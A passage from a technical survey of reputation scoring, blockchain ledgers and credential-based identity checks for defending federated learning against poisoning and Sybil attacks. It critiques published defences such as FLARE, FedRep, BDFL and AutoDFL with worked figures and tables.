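0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01

per round. The server drew 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, so an average client took part 20 times. Its reputation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3 by the end of training, still above the initial exclusion limit of 0.25. If the server missed more than a sixth of the poisoned rounds, the reputation would rise instead. The steps alone would therefore hardly restrain such an attacker, and the defence has to rely on its three measures.

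Recovery looks almost impossible for an excluded client. In the published algorithm, a client below the exclusion limit loses another 0.15 of reputation every round, whether or not it takes part, and the server selects only clients that meet the reputation threshold. An honest client excluded by mistake would reach 0 within a few rounds and apparently stay there.

### FLARE under six attacks

The simulated clients trained models to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers in street photographs (SVHN). Between 5% and 30% of the clients were malicious. Besides the adaptive attack, the malicious clients flipped labels, sent random noise, enlarged their updates or used A Little Is Enough, the stealthy attack from the reconnection simulation. In the sixth attack, statistical mimicry, each malicious client added a small drift in a constant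 direction to its honest update.

The study compared *FLARE* with seven methods: plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust (which relies on validation data held by the server), FLAME (which limits the size of updates and adds noise), BREA (which makes secure aggregation resistant to malicious clients) and RepuNet (a reputation system for training without a central server). It reports that *FLARE* reached its target accuracy in the fewest rounds and had the highest or nearly the highest final accuracy. The table gives *FLARE*'s accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious.

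| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Adaptive, 30% of rounds poisoned | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| A Little Is Enough | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

Attackers that alternated between good and bad behaviour did about as much harm as those that always sent noise, partly because the reputation scores reflected past conduct. When the researchers switched off the gradual loss of reputation, accuracy under the adaptive attack fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell further, by 9 to 12 points, when they fully included or excluded doubtful clients instead of reducing their weights.

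The A Little Is Enough attack ruined the model on both harder datasets. Its updates resemble honest ones in every round, so the server has little misconduct to record. The study also reports that *FLARE* detected attackers better than all seven alternatives, but that comparison covers only MNIST.

Some of the detection figures are also doubtful. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of accused clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server accuses. The F1 score is 0.916 under the adaptive attack on MNIST, but the same table gives 0.958 for a run with no attackers to detect. Its scores for A Little Is Enough (0.863, 0.293 and 0.226) match the accuracies above exactly. The F1 scores therefore probably measure how well the model classifies images.

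*FLARE* assumes that clients cannot forge identities. If they could, an attacker with a reputation near 0 would return under a new identity with a reputation of 0.5, which is enough for full weight early in training. The simulated attackers also kept to a fixed ratio of good to bad rounds, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to evade* that attackers can learn to adapt to a score they cannot see.

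### One client turns bad and another turns good

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) followed two clients that permanently changed their behaviour. Its experiment ran for 500 rounds with 100 clients, all starting at a reputation of 0. Clients passed their encrypted updates to one another before one of them submitted the updates, so the server could not tell which client had made each one. A good update raised the reputation of its maker and of the first client that passed it on by 0.005 each, while a bad update lowered its maker's reputation by 0.01. Ninety clients always sent good updates, and the other ten sent bad ones 80% of the time.

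At round 100, one honest client began sending bad updates 80% of the time. Its reputation fell to the malicious clients' average by about round 260. One malicious client became honest, also at round 100, and its reputation reached the honest clients' average at about round 360. The researchers concluded that newcomers can earn a high reputation, but that the effort "clearly discourages malicious peers from performing whitewashing or Sybil attacks".

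The experiment does not test that conclusion, because no client changed its name. A client whose reputation is already near 0 gains nothing from a new name, because new clients start at 0. Slow recovery does not add to this deterrent, since the client's score would rise just as slowly under either name.

Slow recovery deters clients that want to be trusted later, but it may not deter an attacker that only wants to submit bad updates. The server randomly discards about half of the updates from clients with a reputation of 0 without examining them, and examines the rest. An attacker with two new identities can therefore get about as many updates examined as one trusted client, if other low-scoring clients agree to pass its updates on. Whether these updates do harm depends on the server's filter.

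The experiment measures how long probation lasts for an honest newcomer, because the reformed client was in nearly the same position. That client needed about 260 rounds to reach a high reputation, whereas the original honest clients had done so by about round 100. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, newcomers face very high dues. A newcomer probably takes longer because clients don't pass on updates from anyone whose reputation is more than 0.03 below their own. The original honest clients rose together, but a late arrival must at first rely on other low-scoring clients, many of them malicious, to pass on its updates.

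### Scores for regular attendance

In the co-utility scheme, a client also loses reputation when it is absent. Whenever the highest reputation exceeds 1, the scheme divides all reputations by that value. If the best client gains 0.01 in a round, an absent client loses about 1% of its reputation, and after 70 such rounds it has lost half. The rule is meant to stop clients from building a high reputation and then doing no more work, but it equally penalises a phone that has no signal.

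FedRep, the method in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025), scores attendance explicitly. It targets clients that save effort without meaning to damage the model. In each round, the server evaluates a client as

0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × attendance + 0.2 × steadiness

where alignment is the similarity between the client's update and the sum of all updates, attendance is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part, and steadiness measures how little the size of its updates varies. The reputation is a moving average that keeps 90% of its old value each round. It affects the weight of the client's updates and the payment it receives.

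Suppose two phones both have an alignment of 0.9 and a steadiness of 1. One responds every time and gets an evaluation of 0.95. The other loses its connection half the time and gets 0.80, so its updates have about 16% less weight than the first phone's, in addition to the rounds it misses. A client that skips half its rounds to save battery also gets 0.80, so the score cannot distinguish it from the phone that loses its connection.

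If a client's reputation falls below a limit, the server selects it less often. This reduces its attendance, which lowers its reputation further, so a temporary loss of connection could have a lasting effect.

In the simulations, up to 60% of clients were strategic. Some trained for only a fifth of the required steps, some skipped half the rounds at random, some were honest for the first 30% of rounds and then lazy, and some coordinated in small groups. With 40% strategic clients on CIFAR-10, FedRep reached an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 73.8% for FedTrust, an earlier trust score. Without the attendance measure, FedRep's accuracy fell by 4.2%. The clients that skipped rounds were all strategic, so this gain in accuracy does not show how much the measure would penalise honest clients with poor connections.

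The published formula also counts the rounds in which the server selected the client, and the server selected only 10% of clients per round. Even a client that took part every time it was selected would then have an attendance of about 0.1, and no client could score much above 0.73. The study reports honest reputations above 0.85, so the code presumably counts how often a client responds when invited. *FLARE* has a similar ambiguity in its measure of temporal behaviour. It also penalises irregular response times heavily. If it measures them in seconds, a standard deviation of two seconds reduces that part of the score from 0.3 to 0.06.

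Scoring clients by attendance can favour attackers. In the example from Maric and Abbas, malicious clients were always online while honest ones joined one round in ten, so an attendance score would rank those attackers above every honest client. A server has good reason to track which clients respond reliably so it can plan rounds, but it should keep that record separate from its judgement of whether their updates are harmful.

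Probation is much shorter in FedRep than in the co-utility scheme. An optional rule bases a newcomer's reputation on its first five rounds, and honest newcomers then catch up with established clients after 20 rounds, compared with more than 40 when they start with a fixed score. However, a lazy client with a reputation below 0.3 could exploit this rule by taking a new name, training properly for five rounds and starting again with a good score.

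### Honest clients with rare data

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model to recognise diseases, and only two have patients with a certain rare disease. For a parameter that helps recognise it, the other 18 hospitals send updates around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while these two send 5. The two look like outliers, and because their updates resemble each other, FoolsGold could wrongly classify them as Sybils. If the server ignores their updates, the model does not learn to recognise the disease, so the two hospitals send nearly the same updates in the next round.

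Longer observation makes this worse. These hospitals differ from the rest consistently, so the difference does not average out, and with every round the server gathers more evidence that they are malicious.

The consistency measure in *FLARE* should favour the two hospitals, because each hospital's updates agree with its own past ones. However, it would equally favour a client that poisons the model in the same way every round. The anomaly score would still count against the hospitals, and *FLARE* lists protecting clients with "rare but valid data" as future work.

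Two studies measured how often defences reject honest clients in general. Bouchiha and Blanc used 20 clients, six of them malicious, and two kinds of backdoor attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) includes runs with 100 to 400 clients, all honest. The table gives the range across datasets.

| Defence | Honest clients rejected, backdoor attacks | Honest clients rejected, no attackers |
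|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 25–26% | 35% |
| SSMTD | 46–47% | Not tested |
| FLAME | 38–41% | 35–44% |
| FLDetector | Not tested | 32–48% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0–8% |
| SafeFL-CL | Not tested | 0–2% |

The 35% for Multi-Krum comes from a separate run by Bouchiha and Blanc on one dataset. DeepSight's 0% is not evidence that it works well, because it also detected no attackers in their tests. The figures for SafeFL-CL, which the second study proposes, need some caution because, in the same results, a related method reportedly clears 92–99% of honest clients even though it is designed to treat half of all clients as suspicious in every round.

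Multi-Krum's errors come largely from a fixed quota. It kept 13 of the 20 updates in every round, so it had to reject seven, or 35%, even when all clients were honest. If it catches all six attackers, it rejects only one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. Bouchiha and Blanc found that it rejected 7% of honest clients when the attack began in the first round, 18% when it began in round 30 and 26% when it began in round 60. In a run of 100 rounds, the quota alone would produce rates of about 7%, 16% and 24%, because until the attack begins, Multi-Krum can reject only clients that are behaving honestly. Bouchiha and Blanc instead suggest that the rate rises because a late start gives attackers more time to blend in.

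These rates barely changed when clients held different data. On photographs of clothing, Multi-Krum rejected 25.6% of honest clients whether or not their data were similar. This average doesn't show whether clients with rare data are rejected more often than others. At this rate, the server rejects between three and four of the 14 honest clients per round. If it always rejects the same few, they end up with a reputation near 0, whereas all 14 end up with fairly good reputations if the errors are spread evenly.

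Bouchiha and Blanc also report final reputations. With Multi-Krum, honest clients averaged about 0.80 and malicious ones about 0.08. With SSMTD, honest clients averaged about 0.65. But they calculated these values assuming that every honest client had the same chance of rejection in each round, which kept the reputations of honest clients close together. The results therefore do not show what happens to a client with rare data.

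SafeFL-CL ignores a suspicious update only for the current round instead of permanently removing the client, because some of the removed clients could be honest. This limits the harm from false accusations, but it gives a malicious client another chance in every round.

### Flaws in how researchers test defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About 30% tested their defence only on MNIST, and 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Around half gave all clients similar data, and only 24% simulated cross-device training. Just 4% reported results for individual clients. Readers need these results to see whether a defence fails clients with unusual data.

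The choice of dataset can reverse a result. *Decoding FL Defenses* tested the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST, but the drop reached 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction from earlier rounds, found every attacker on MNIST without flagging any honest clients. It found none on FEMNIST, a set of characters in many people's handwriting. FLDetector also needs regular updates from each client, so it is unsuitable for phones, which the server selects only occasionally.

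*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) presents a defence that keeps a temporary record of suspicious clients and lets them regain trust. This defence, too, was tested only on MNIST, where it reached 84% accuracy under attack, compared with 41% for plain averaging. Given the results for the trimmed mean and FLDetector, this gives little reason to expect a similar gain on harder data.

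A defence's failure in a simulation is usually more informative than its success, because a success covers only the kinds of attackers and honest clients that the researchers included. When the A Little Is Enough attack ruins a model that *FLARE* is protecting, *FLARE* has a real weakness, at least with those settings.

Khan and colleagues do not include fixed client identities among the flaws they identify, so researchers could follow all their recommendations without testing a defence against a client that returns under a new name. Adding this test to an existing simulation should take little work. Any client that the server excludes would rejoin with the newcomer score, some honest clients would lose their connection at random or hold rare data, and the researchers would report each group's scores separately.

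## Prototypes that record reputation with smart contracts

When a server keeps the reputation scores, a client whose score drops cannot tell whether the server made a mistake or cheated. Some researchers therefore keep the scores, or the evidence behind them, on a blockchain, where the server cannot quietly change them. Smart contracts can also hold deposits and make payments, so a client with a low score can lose money as well as influence.

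### One client from registration to return

The designs differ, but a client typically goes through steps like those below. The step for submitting an update follows the system in *AutoDFL* (Dif, Bouchiha and colleagues, 2025). The scores and penalties come from *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (Shrestha, 2026), which describes a design but does not test it.

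1. The client creates a blockchain address, an account number derived from a cryptographic key, and registers it with the contract. It also pays in a deposit, called its stake. Say this is 100 tokens.
2. The client trains on its own data and uploads the update to IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address is a hash of its content (a short digital fingerprint). It sends only the hash to the contract. The update would be far too large for a blockchain, but the hash shows later which file the client submitted.
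3. Outside the blockchain, a coordinator tests the update. It accepts the update if accuracy on test data does not fall and a measure of the update's similarity to the others reaches 0.20.
4. The coordinator calculates a new trust score from the client's accuracy, consistency, data quality and frequency of participation. With a score of at least 0.40, the client may join the next round. Between 0.25 and 0.40, it may join at most every second round and receives at most half its pay. Below 0.25, it has to sit out two rounds.
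5. The coordinator sends the contract a summary of accepted updates, payments and penalties, and the contract carries them out. If two of the client's updates fail the test within five rounds, the contract takes 10% of the stake, here 10 tokens, and suspends the client for two rounds. For a further period of five rounds, the client's trust score cannot exceed 0.60.

The contract's published functions cover registration, closing a round, payment and slashing, but not withdrawal, so it is unclear what a client gets back when it leaves. If the client returns under the same address, the contract still has its record, although the trust score fades during long absences. A client that returns under a new address gets the newcomer score, which determines whether it starts with full rights or on probation. Shrestha doesn't specify that score.

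This design slashes a client's stake only for updates that fail the test, which the coordinator already leaves out of the model. A poisoned update that passes the test enters the model and earns a reward. Slashing still makes repeated attempts expensive, but a client loses stake only if two of its updates fail within five rounds, so a client that fails only once every five rounds never loses any.

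### Recording a verdict or computing a score

In *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two uses of a blockchain in reputation systems. It can be a ledger for scores and the evidence behind them, or it can run a smart contract that computes the scores. Of the 16 systems they compare, 13 use the blockchain as a ledger, and five of those also compute scores in a contract. The other three do neither.

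Shrestha's design is also a ledger. The coordinator publishes a report for each round, so participants can check that payments follow from the reported scores. They would also need the clients' updates and the test data to check the scores.

When a smart contract computes the reputation score, everyone can check the arithmetic, but someone outside the contract still has to evaluate the updates. If the contract tested them itself, every node of the blockchain would have to repeat the test, and attackers could see the test data.

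Cai and colleagues describe a popular formula for turning evaluations into a score. In simplified form, a client's direct reputation is

(1 − u) × p + α × u

where p is the share of its evaluations that were positive, u is the share of its data packets that fail to arrive, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much credit to give under uncertainty. Take α = 0.5. A client with 20% positive evaluations that loses 10% of its packets has a reputation of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23. If it loses half its packets, its reputation rises to 0.35. Every node would confirm that 0.35 is the correct result of the formula, although a bad client has just improved its score by having a worse connection.

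Without outside help, a contract can check only what is visible on the blockchain, such as whether a message arrived before a deadline. *Decentralized coordination for resilient federated learning* (Ferretti, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) uses deadline checks to handle clients that fail during training. A contract can't start by itself, so when a round's time limit has passed, the remaining clients call it to report the delay. The contract checks the time, counts the reports and, once there are enough, lets the round continue without the missing clients.

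One of the clients also acts as aggregator, combining everyone's updates. If it fails, the contract elects another. Ferretti and colleagues simulated three election rules with 30 clients: taking turns, choosing the client that has been online longest without a failure, and choosing the one that has held the role most often. When all clients were equally reliable, training finished soonest with taking turns.

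In another simulation, ten clients had a failure rate of 10% per round, ten had 20% and ten had 30%. Under the rule that favours time online, almost every aggregator came from the most reliable ten. A malicious client that never disconnects would therefore have a good chance of becoming aggregator, and the aggregator can decrypt every update and decide what goes into the model.

This system has no score for misconduct, and a client earns the same fee for a harmful update as for a useful one. It relies on an administrator who approves all participants before training begins. A client that fails can rejoin in a later round without registering again, because the list of members doesn't change.

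### BDFL and its auditors

*Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (Zhang, Hua and Qian, 2023) describes BDFL, an earlier system that tried to evaluate updates without a central server. Clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. Before using a neighbour's model, a client can ask a committee of auditors to test it. Any device can become an auditor by locking a deposit in a contract. The auditors measure the model's accuracy on shared test data, and the contract discards outlying results and averages the rest. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign the verdict.

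Every new client starts with a reputation of 0.5. The contract compares the accuracy of the client's model with the average over the last 20 rounds of training. If the accuracy is more than two standard deviations below that average, the client's reputation is halved. If it is above average, the reputation rises by 0.01 per standard deviation. Otherwise, the reputation stays the same. The auditors periodically write new scores to the blockchain and permanently remove clients whose scores are very low.

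Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and the management of their reputations on a single desktop computer. When 30% of the clients were malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits was 0.73% lower than in a run without attackers with the reputation mechanism, and 10.28% lower without it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2.49% and 19.20% lower, respectively.

These figures probably overstate what the scores contributed. In the runs without the mechanism, honest clients used poisoned models without any check, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the auditors' tests and the scores. A third set of runs, in which auditors tested every model but kept no scores, would have separated the two effects.

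Based on its score, the system expelled one attacker after round 95, although it had sent poisoned models in only five of about 100 rounds. Five halvings alone reduce a score of 0.5 to 0.016. But BDFL requires deposits only from auditors, so a client that registered again would return to 0.5 without paying a deposit. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this.

The same rule can also penalize honest clients. If accuracies are normally distributed, about 2.3% of honest models will fall below the limit by chance once the models stop improving. Over 100 rounds, an honest client would have a 90% chance of losing half its reputation at least once. It would gain about 0.004 per round on average, so it would need more than 100 rounds to recover from 0.45 to 0.9. In the simulation, honest clients' scores rose steadily, probably because accuracy was still improving and most new models beat the recent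 average. BDFL also helps clients with low scores recover by letting them have auditors approve a model in advance and send it with proof of the approval.

### How reputations inherit a detector's errors

AutoDFL scores an update by how much it improves the shared model's accuracy and reduces its error on test data. This works well against attacks that visibly damage the model. But a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so a client that plants one can still get a good score.

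Bouchiha and Blanc tested this in August 2026. Their comparison exposed weaknesses in *AutoDFL*, which Bouchiha had co-written. They also tested Multi-Krum, FLAME, DeepSight, SSMTD, NNM and their own R2-NNM. SSMTD compares updates with a reference model and filters out those below the median. NNM averages each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Multi-Krum, and R2-NNM gives neighbours with higher reputations more weight in that average.

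The table shows results for one backdoor attack, A3FL, on photographs of clothing. Six of the 20 clients were malicious, and the data differed between clients. The gap is the difference between the average reputations of honest and malicious clients.

| Detector | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Honest reputation | Malicious reputation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM | 96.2% | 25.5% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
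| NNM | 96.0% | 25.6% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.0% | 25.6% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| FLAME | 96.3% | 41.4% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| SSMTD | 96.8% | 46.9% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| AutoDFL | 49.2% | 28.7% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the gaps were within 0.04 of these. When clients held similar photographs of clothing, AutoDFL rejected 92% of malicious updates, and the gap widened to 0.67.

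According to the study's text, AutoDFL leaves malicious clients with reputations of up to about 0.85 when data are uneven, but the results table shows at most 0.42. The lower figure is more plausible because malicious clients reached only 0.76 with DeepSight, which accepted all their updates, and they should not score higher with AutoDFL, which rejected half. Even 0.42 is a serious failure, because a server that weighted updates by reputation would give a malicious client 54% as much weight as an honest one, compared with 12% under R2-NNM.

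AutoDFL did even worse in one test on traffic signs. It caught 18% of the malicious updates in a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when clients had similar data. Random choice would have caught 35%, because AutoDFL, like Multi-Krum, rejected seven of 20 updates per round. The malicious updates evidently scored better on its accuracy test than the honest ones.

The reputations follow the detectors' error rates almost exactly. Within about 0.02, the gaps in the table equal

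0.21 + 0.70 × (share of malicious updates rejected − share of honest updates rejected)

For AutoDFL, this gives 0.21 + 0.70 × (0.492 − 0.287) ≈ 0.35. The close fit is expected because Bouchiha and Blanc simulated the reputations from these error rates instead of taking them from the training runs. The simulation shows how errors turn into scores, but it could not have shown that a long record corrects those errors.

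DeepSight treated honest and malicious clients identically but still produced a constant gap of 0.21 between them. Part of the reputation formula measures how far an update lies from the others, and the simulation apparently assumed that malicious updates lie further out. Without this assumption, the gap for DeepSight would be zero. A careful attacker would try to keep malicious updates close to the others.

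Using reputations to help detect attackers made little difference, since NNM and R2-NNM gave nearly identical results. Relying on reputations too much made detection worse. On traffic signs, R2-NNM rejected 96–97% of malicious updates when reputation had a quarter or half of its maximum influence on the averaging, but only 91–92% at full influence, probably because a malicious client with a good score then pulls its neighbours' updates towards its own.

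Bouchiha and Blanc took no measurements on a blockchain, but storing the scores there would not have changed them. A smart contract would protect AutoDFL's 0.42 from tampering just as well as R2-NNM's 0.10. The ledger prevents anyone from altering a verdict later, so its value depends on how good the verdict was. It may even make errors harder to correct if the contract has no appeals procedure.

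### Who may judge

Someone outside the contract has to evaluate the updates, and that evaluator can lie. In Shrestha's design, the coordinator evaluates them and could have an honest client's stake slashed by falsely reporting two failures. AutoDFL and the system of Bouchiha and Blanc use an oracle network, a group of computers that supply a contract with information from outside the blockchain. Bouchiha and Blanc assume that this network is secure and do not analyze collusion among evaluators.

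To discourage dishonesty, BDFL takes the deposits of auditors who repeatedly submit wrong results. The contract has no correct result to compare against, so it treats results that differ strongly from the majority as wrong. A verdict needs the signatures of two thirds of the auditors. If ten auditors are honest, an attacker who registers six more can block every verdict, because ten of 16 is less than two thirds. An attacker who registers 20 controls two thirds of the committee and can sign any verdict alone. The ten honest auditors would then be the outliers and lose their deposits, while the attacker would keep its own. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers control no more than a third of the auditors.

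Clients can also rate one another. *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, by von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), describes a contract that stores every participant's ratings of the others and computes overall scores from them. Participants then use the scores as weights when they combine models. Malicious participants can exploit this by badmouthing, which means giving honest participants bad ratings or praising each other. Von der Assen and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier systems and found none that had been tested against attacks on the reputations themselves.

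They ran such tests on a private Ethereum network, with participants learning to recognise handwritten digits, and report that the system withstood both poisoned models and badmouthing. They assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Cheng and Friedman's theorem suggests that ratings between participants are much less reliable if one party can add as many raters as it likes. Storage is another limit, because every node of the blockchain has to store every opinion. If everyone rates everyone else, 100 participants produce 9,900 opinions and 1,000 produce 999,000.

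Slashing is easier to justify when misconduct leaves proof. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that pays clients for their contributions. If the aggregator records different rewards on the blockchain from those it announced to the clients, a client can challenge the record, and the aggregator loses its deposit unless it answers with a valid cryptographic proof. A client that makes an unfounded challenge loses its own deposit. No comparable proof exists for poisoning, because nobody else sees the client's data. *SettleFL* therefore takes the evaluation of clients as given and guarantees only that they receive the rewards someone else has decided on.

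### Fees and delays

Public blockchains charge for every operation. Ethereum measures the work in units called gas, whose price changes with demand. Liang and colleagues give detailed recent figures for their payment contract, which has much the same costs as one that stores reputations. They ran it on a public Ethereum test network with 800 clients and 50 rounds, and converted the gas into dollars at February 2026 prices.

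| Cost | Rewards open to challenge | Rewards with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one round | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Recording all 50 rounds | $0.47 | $2.08 |
| Paying all 800 clients | $3.43 | $3.43 |
| Total, including setup | $4.00 | $5.54 |

Recording a round is cheap because the contract stores one fingerprint of the whole list of rewards instead of 800 separate numbers. In the first version, the record stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. In the second, the aggregator attaches a short proof that the record follows the rules, so the record is final immediately.

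A contract that stored every client's reputation separately would cost more. Ethereum charges about 5,000 gas to change a stored number, so updating 800 scores in each of 50 rounds would take about 200 million gas, or roughly $29 at the same prices, before other charges. Storing a hash of the score table instead would reduce this to a few dollars at most, but the scores would have to be kept elsewhere.

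All these amounts depend on the price of gas, which was very low at 0.075 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). At a hundred times that price, the two *SettleFL* runs would have cost $400 and $554. Private blockchains can avoid these charges. Ferretti and colleagues assumed a network without fees and measured gas only to compare operations. Recording the hash of each client's update used the most gas.

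Adding blocks, producing proofs and uploading files all cause delays. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. For 800 clients and 50 rounds, the largest proof in *SettleFL* took 2.2 seconds to produce on a graphics card and 21 to 146 seconds on ordinary processors, depending on the software. With 10 to 80 clients, Ferretti and colleagues measured average upload times to IPFS of 0.2 to 3.6, presumably in seconds, on their own node and 6 to 10 on a public service. Their test files were only 10 kilobytes, enough for about 2,500 parameters, so real updates would take longer.

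Evaluating the updates can take longer than recording the result. In Bouchiha and Blanc's tests, AutoDFL took 17 seconds to evaluate and combine 20 updates and 97 seconds for 200, because it tests each update separately. R2-NNM took 0.3 seconds for 20 updates and 2.3 seconds for 200.

A delay in recording a verdict can also help an attacker. In BDFL, the blockchain receives new scores only periodically, so a client that has just failed a test keeps its old score there until the next update. Neighbours can ask the auditors for the latest score and later compare it with the score recorded on the blockchain. If the two differ, the neighbours can file a dispute, and an auditor that gave a false answer loses its deposit.

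### A new address starts a new record

A computer can create millions of blockchain addresses for free. So when BDFL removes a client "forever", it removes only an identifier, and the client can escape its bad record by registering a new identifier.

The reputation formula of Bouchiha and Blanc makes a new address especially attractive. After each training task, a client's long-term reputation becomes

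w × old reputation + (1 − w) × score for the latest task

where w starts near 0 and grows with the number of tasks the client has completed. Suppose an attacker has a long record, a reputation of 0.10 and a w of 0.8. If it behaves well for one task and scores 0.80, its reputation rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24. Under a new address, the same task would give it a reputation of almost 0.80. The rule lets honest newcomers establish themselves quickly, but it is the opposite of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. The attacker's remaining obstacle is to be selected for that first task, for which the system may require a deposit.

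Low transaction fees make it affordable to keep reputations on a public blockchain, but they don't discourage an attacker from abandoning a bad reputation and registering a new address. At the prices Liang and colleagues used, a registration that took 500,000 gas, more than a simple one should need, would cost about 7 cents, so an attacker could register 1,000 addresses for about $73.

A stake raises the cost of a new identity only if the client can't recover it quickly. Suppose Shrestha's contract slashes 10 of a client's 100 tokens and returns the other 90 when the client leaves. The client can add 10 tokens, register a new address and avoid both the suspension and the cap on its trust score. It loses the 10 tokens whether it stays or leaves, so the loss is a penalty for misconduct but doesn't make a new identity more expensive.

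The contract could instead hold the stake for 20 rounds after a client leaves. An attacker would then need a second stake to return at once, and one with 1,000 tokens could use ten addresses before running out. This slows the attacker but, like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's example, also excludes honest participants who can't afford the stake.

Ferretti and colleagues' contract stops expelled clients from rejoining under new addresses on their own, because only the administrator can add an address, and only before training starts. An expelled client would have to persuade the administrator that its new address belonged to someone else. Admission contracts can record such approvals for a further fee, but the administrator still has to find out who controls each address.

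## A controlled comparison of identity checks and update checks under Sybil attack

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compares an identity check, in which an outside issuer approves participants, with defences that examine only the updates. It tests both against the same kinds of Sybil attack on the same data. The study first appeared in February 2026, with a revised version in November.

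### Identifiers and credentials

The hospitals in this design have decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2022) made a web standard in July 2022. A DID is a line of text with three parts, such as did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The first part marks it as a DID, the second names the method for looking it up, and the third is the identifier. Looking up a DID returns a short document that usually contains a public key. The owner proves control of the DID by signing with the matching secret key.

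No central registry has to approve a new DID. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* that anyone can have as many as they need to keep different roles apart. This is good for privacy, but DIDs alone give no protection against Sybils, because an attacker can create a thousand of them as easily as a thousand blockchain addresses.

A verifiable credential adds a signed statement about the owner by someone else. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the issuer, who makes the statement, the holder, who keeps it, and the verifier, who checks it. In its example, a university certifies that Pat is one of its alumni. The credential contains this claim, details such as the issuer and the period of validity, and a proof, such as a digital signature, that exposes any later change. The signature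 shows that the university made the statement, but the verifier still has to trust that the statement is true.

In the hospital study, the issuer is an accountable authority that vouches for hospitals. It could be the body that licenses them.

### The registry contract

For each blockchain address, the contract stores an expiry date, a mark that shows whether the issuer has revoked the address, and the earliest issue date it will still accept. A hospital takes part as follows:

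1. The issuer checks that the hospital is a real institution and signs a credential with the hospital's address, the issue date and the expiry date.
2. Someone, normally the hospital, sends the credential to the contract. The contract checks the signature and both dates and then authorizes the address.
3. In each round, the hospital trains on its own records and sends the contract a hash of its update. If the address has no valid credential, the contract rejects the message. Otherwise, it records the hash and the sender.
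4. The hospital sends the update itself directly to the server. The server computes the hash and discards the update unless the contract has recorded the same hash from the same sender.
5. The server combines the remaining updates with a rule of its choice, such as plain averaging or the median.

The training runs used a simpler contract, in which the issuer itself adds approved addresses to a list. Tertulino and colleagues tested signed credentials, expiry and revocation separately, without training a model.

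### What the proof assumes

Tertulino and colleagues proved that no update from an identity without a valid credential can contribute to the shared model. They made four assumptions:

- The issuer is accountable and gives credentials only to real institutions.
- Nobody can forge a signature or find a second update with the same hash.
- The blockchain accepts no message with a forged sender, and nobody can alter its records unnoticed.
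- The server combines only updates that the contract has admitted.

The proof rules out each of the attacker's options. An attacker can't sign a credential for its own address without the issuer's secret key. It can't use another hospital's credential, because the signature covers that hospital's address. It can't send a hash from an approved address without that hospital's key. If it intercepts and replaces an approved hospital's update, the replacement doesn't match the hash, and the server discards it.

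These steps rely on the last three assumptions. The assumption about the issuer matters because the proof covers credentials, so a fake hospital with a genuine credential passes every check. The issuer is the identity authority that Douceur found necessary, so an attacker must now deceive or corrupt the issuer to create a Sybil, instead of generating a key. The proof also doesn't cover the quality of the updates that get through.

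### Ten hospitals and up to 15 Sybils

Tertulino and colleagues used 546,028 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records, and divided them randomly among ten simulated hospitals. Of these admissions, 2.16% ended in death. In one random division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. They trained a small neural network with 4,225 parameters to predict death in hospital from seven variables, such as age, insurance and the number of diagnoses.

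Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 97.8% of the time. The study instead reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose two patients who died have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. Only the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model below 0.5 tends to rank survivors as more at risk than patients who died.

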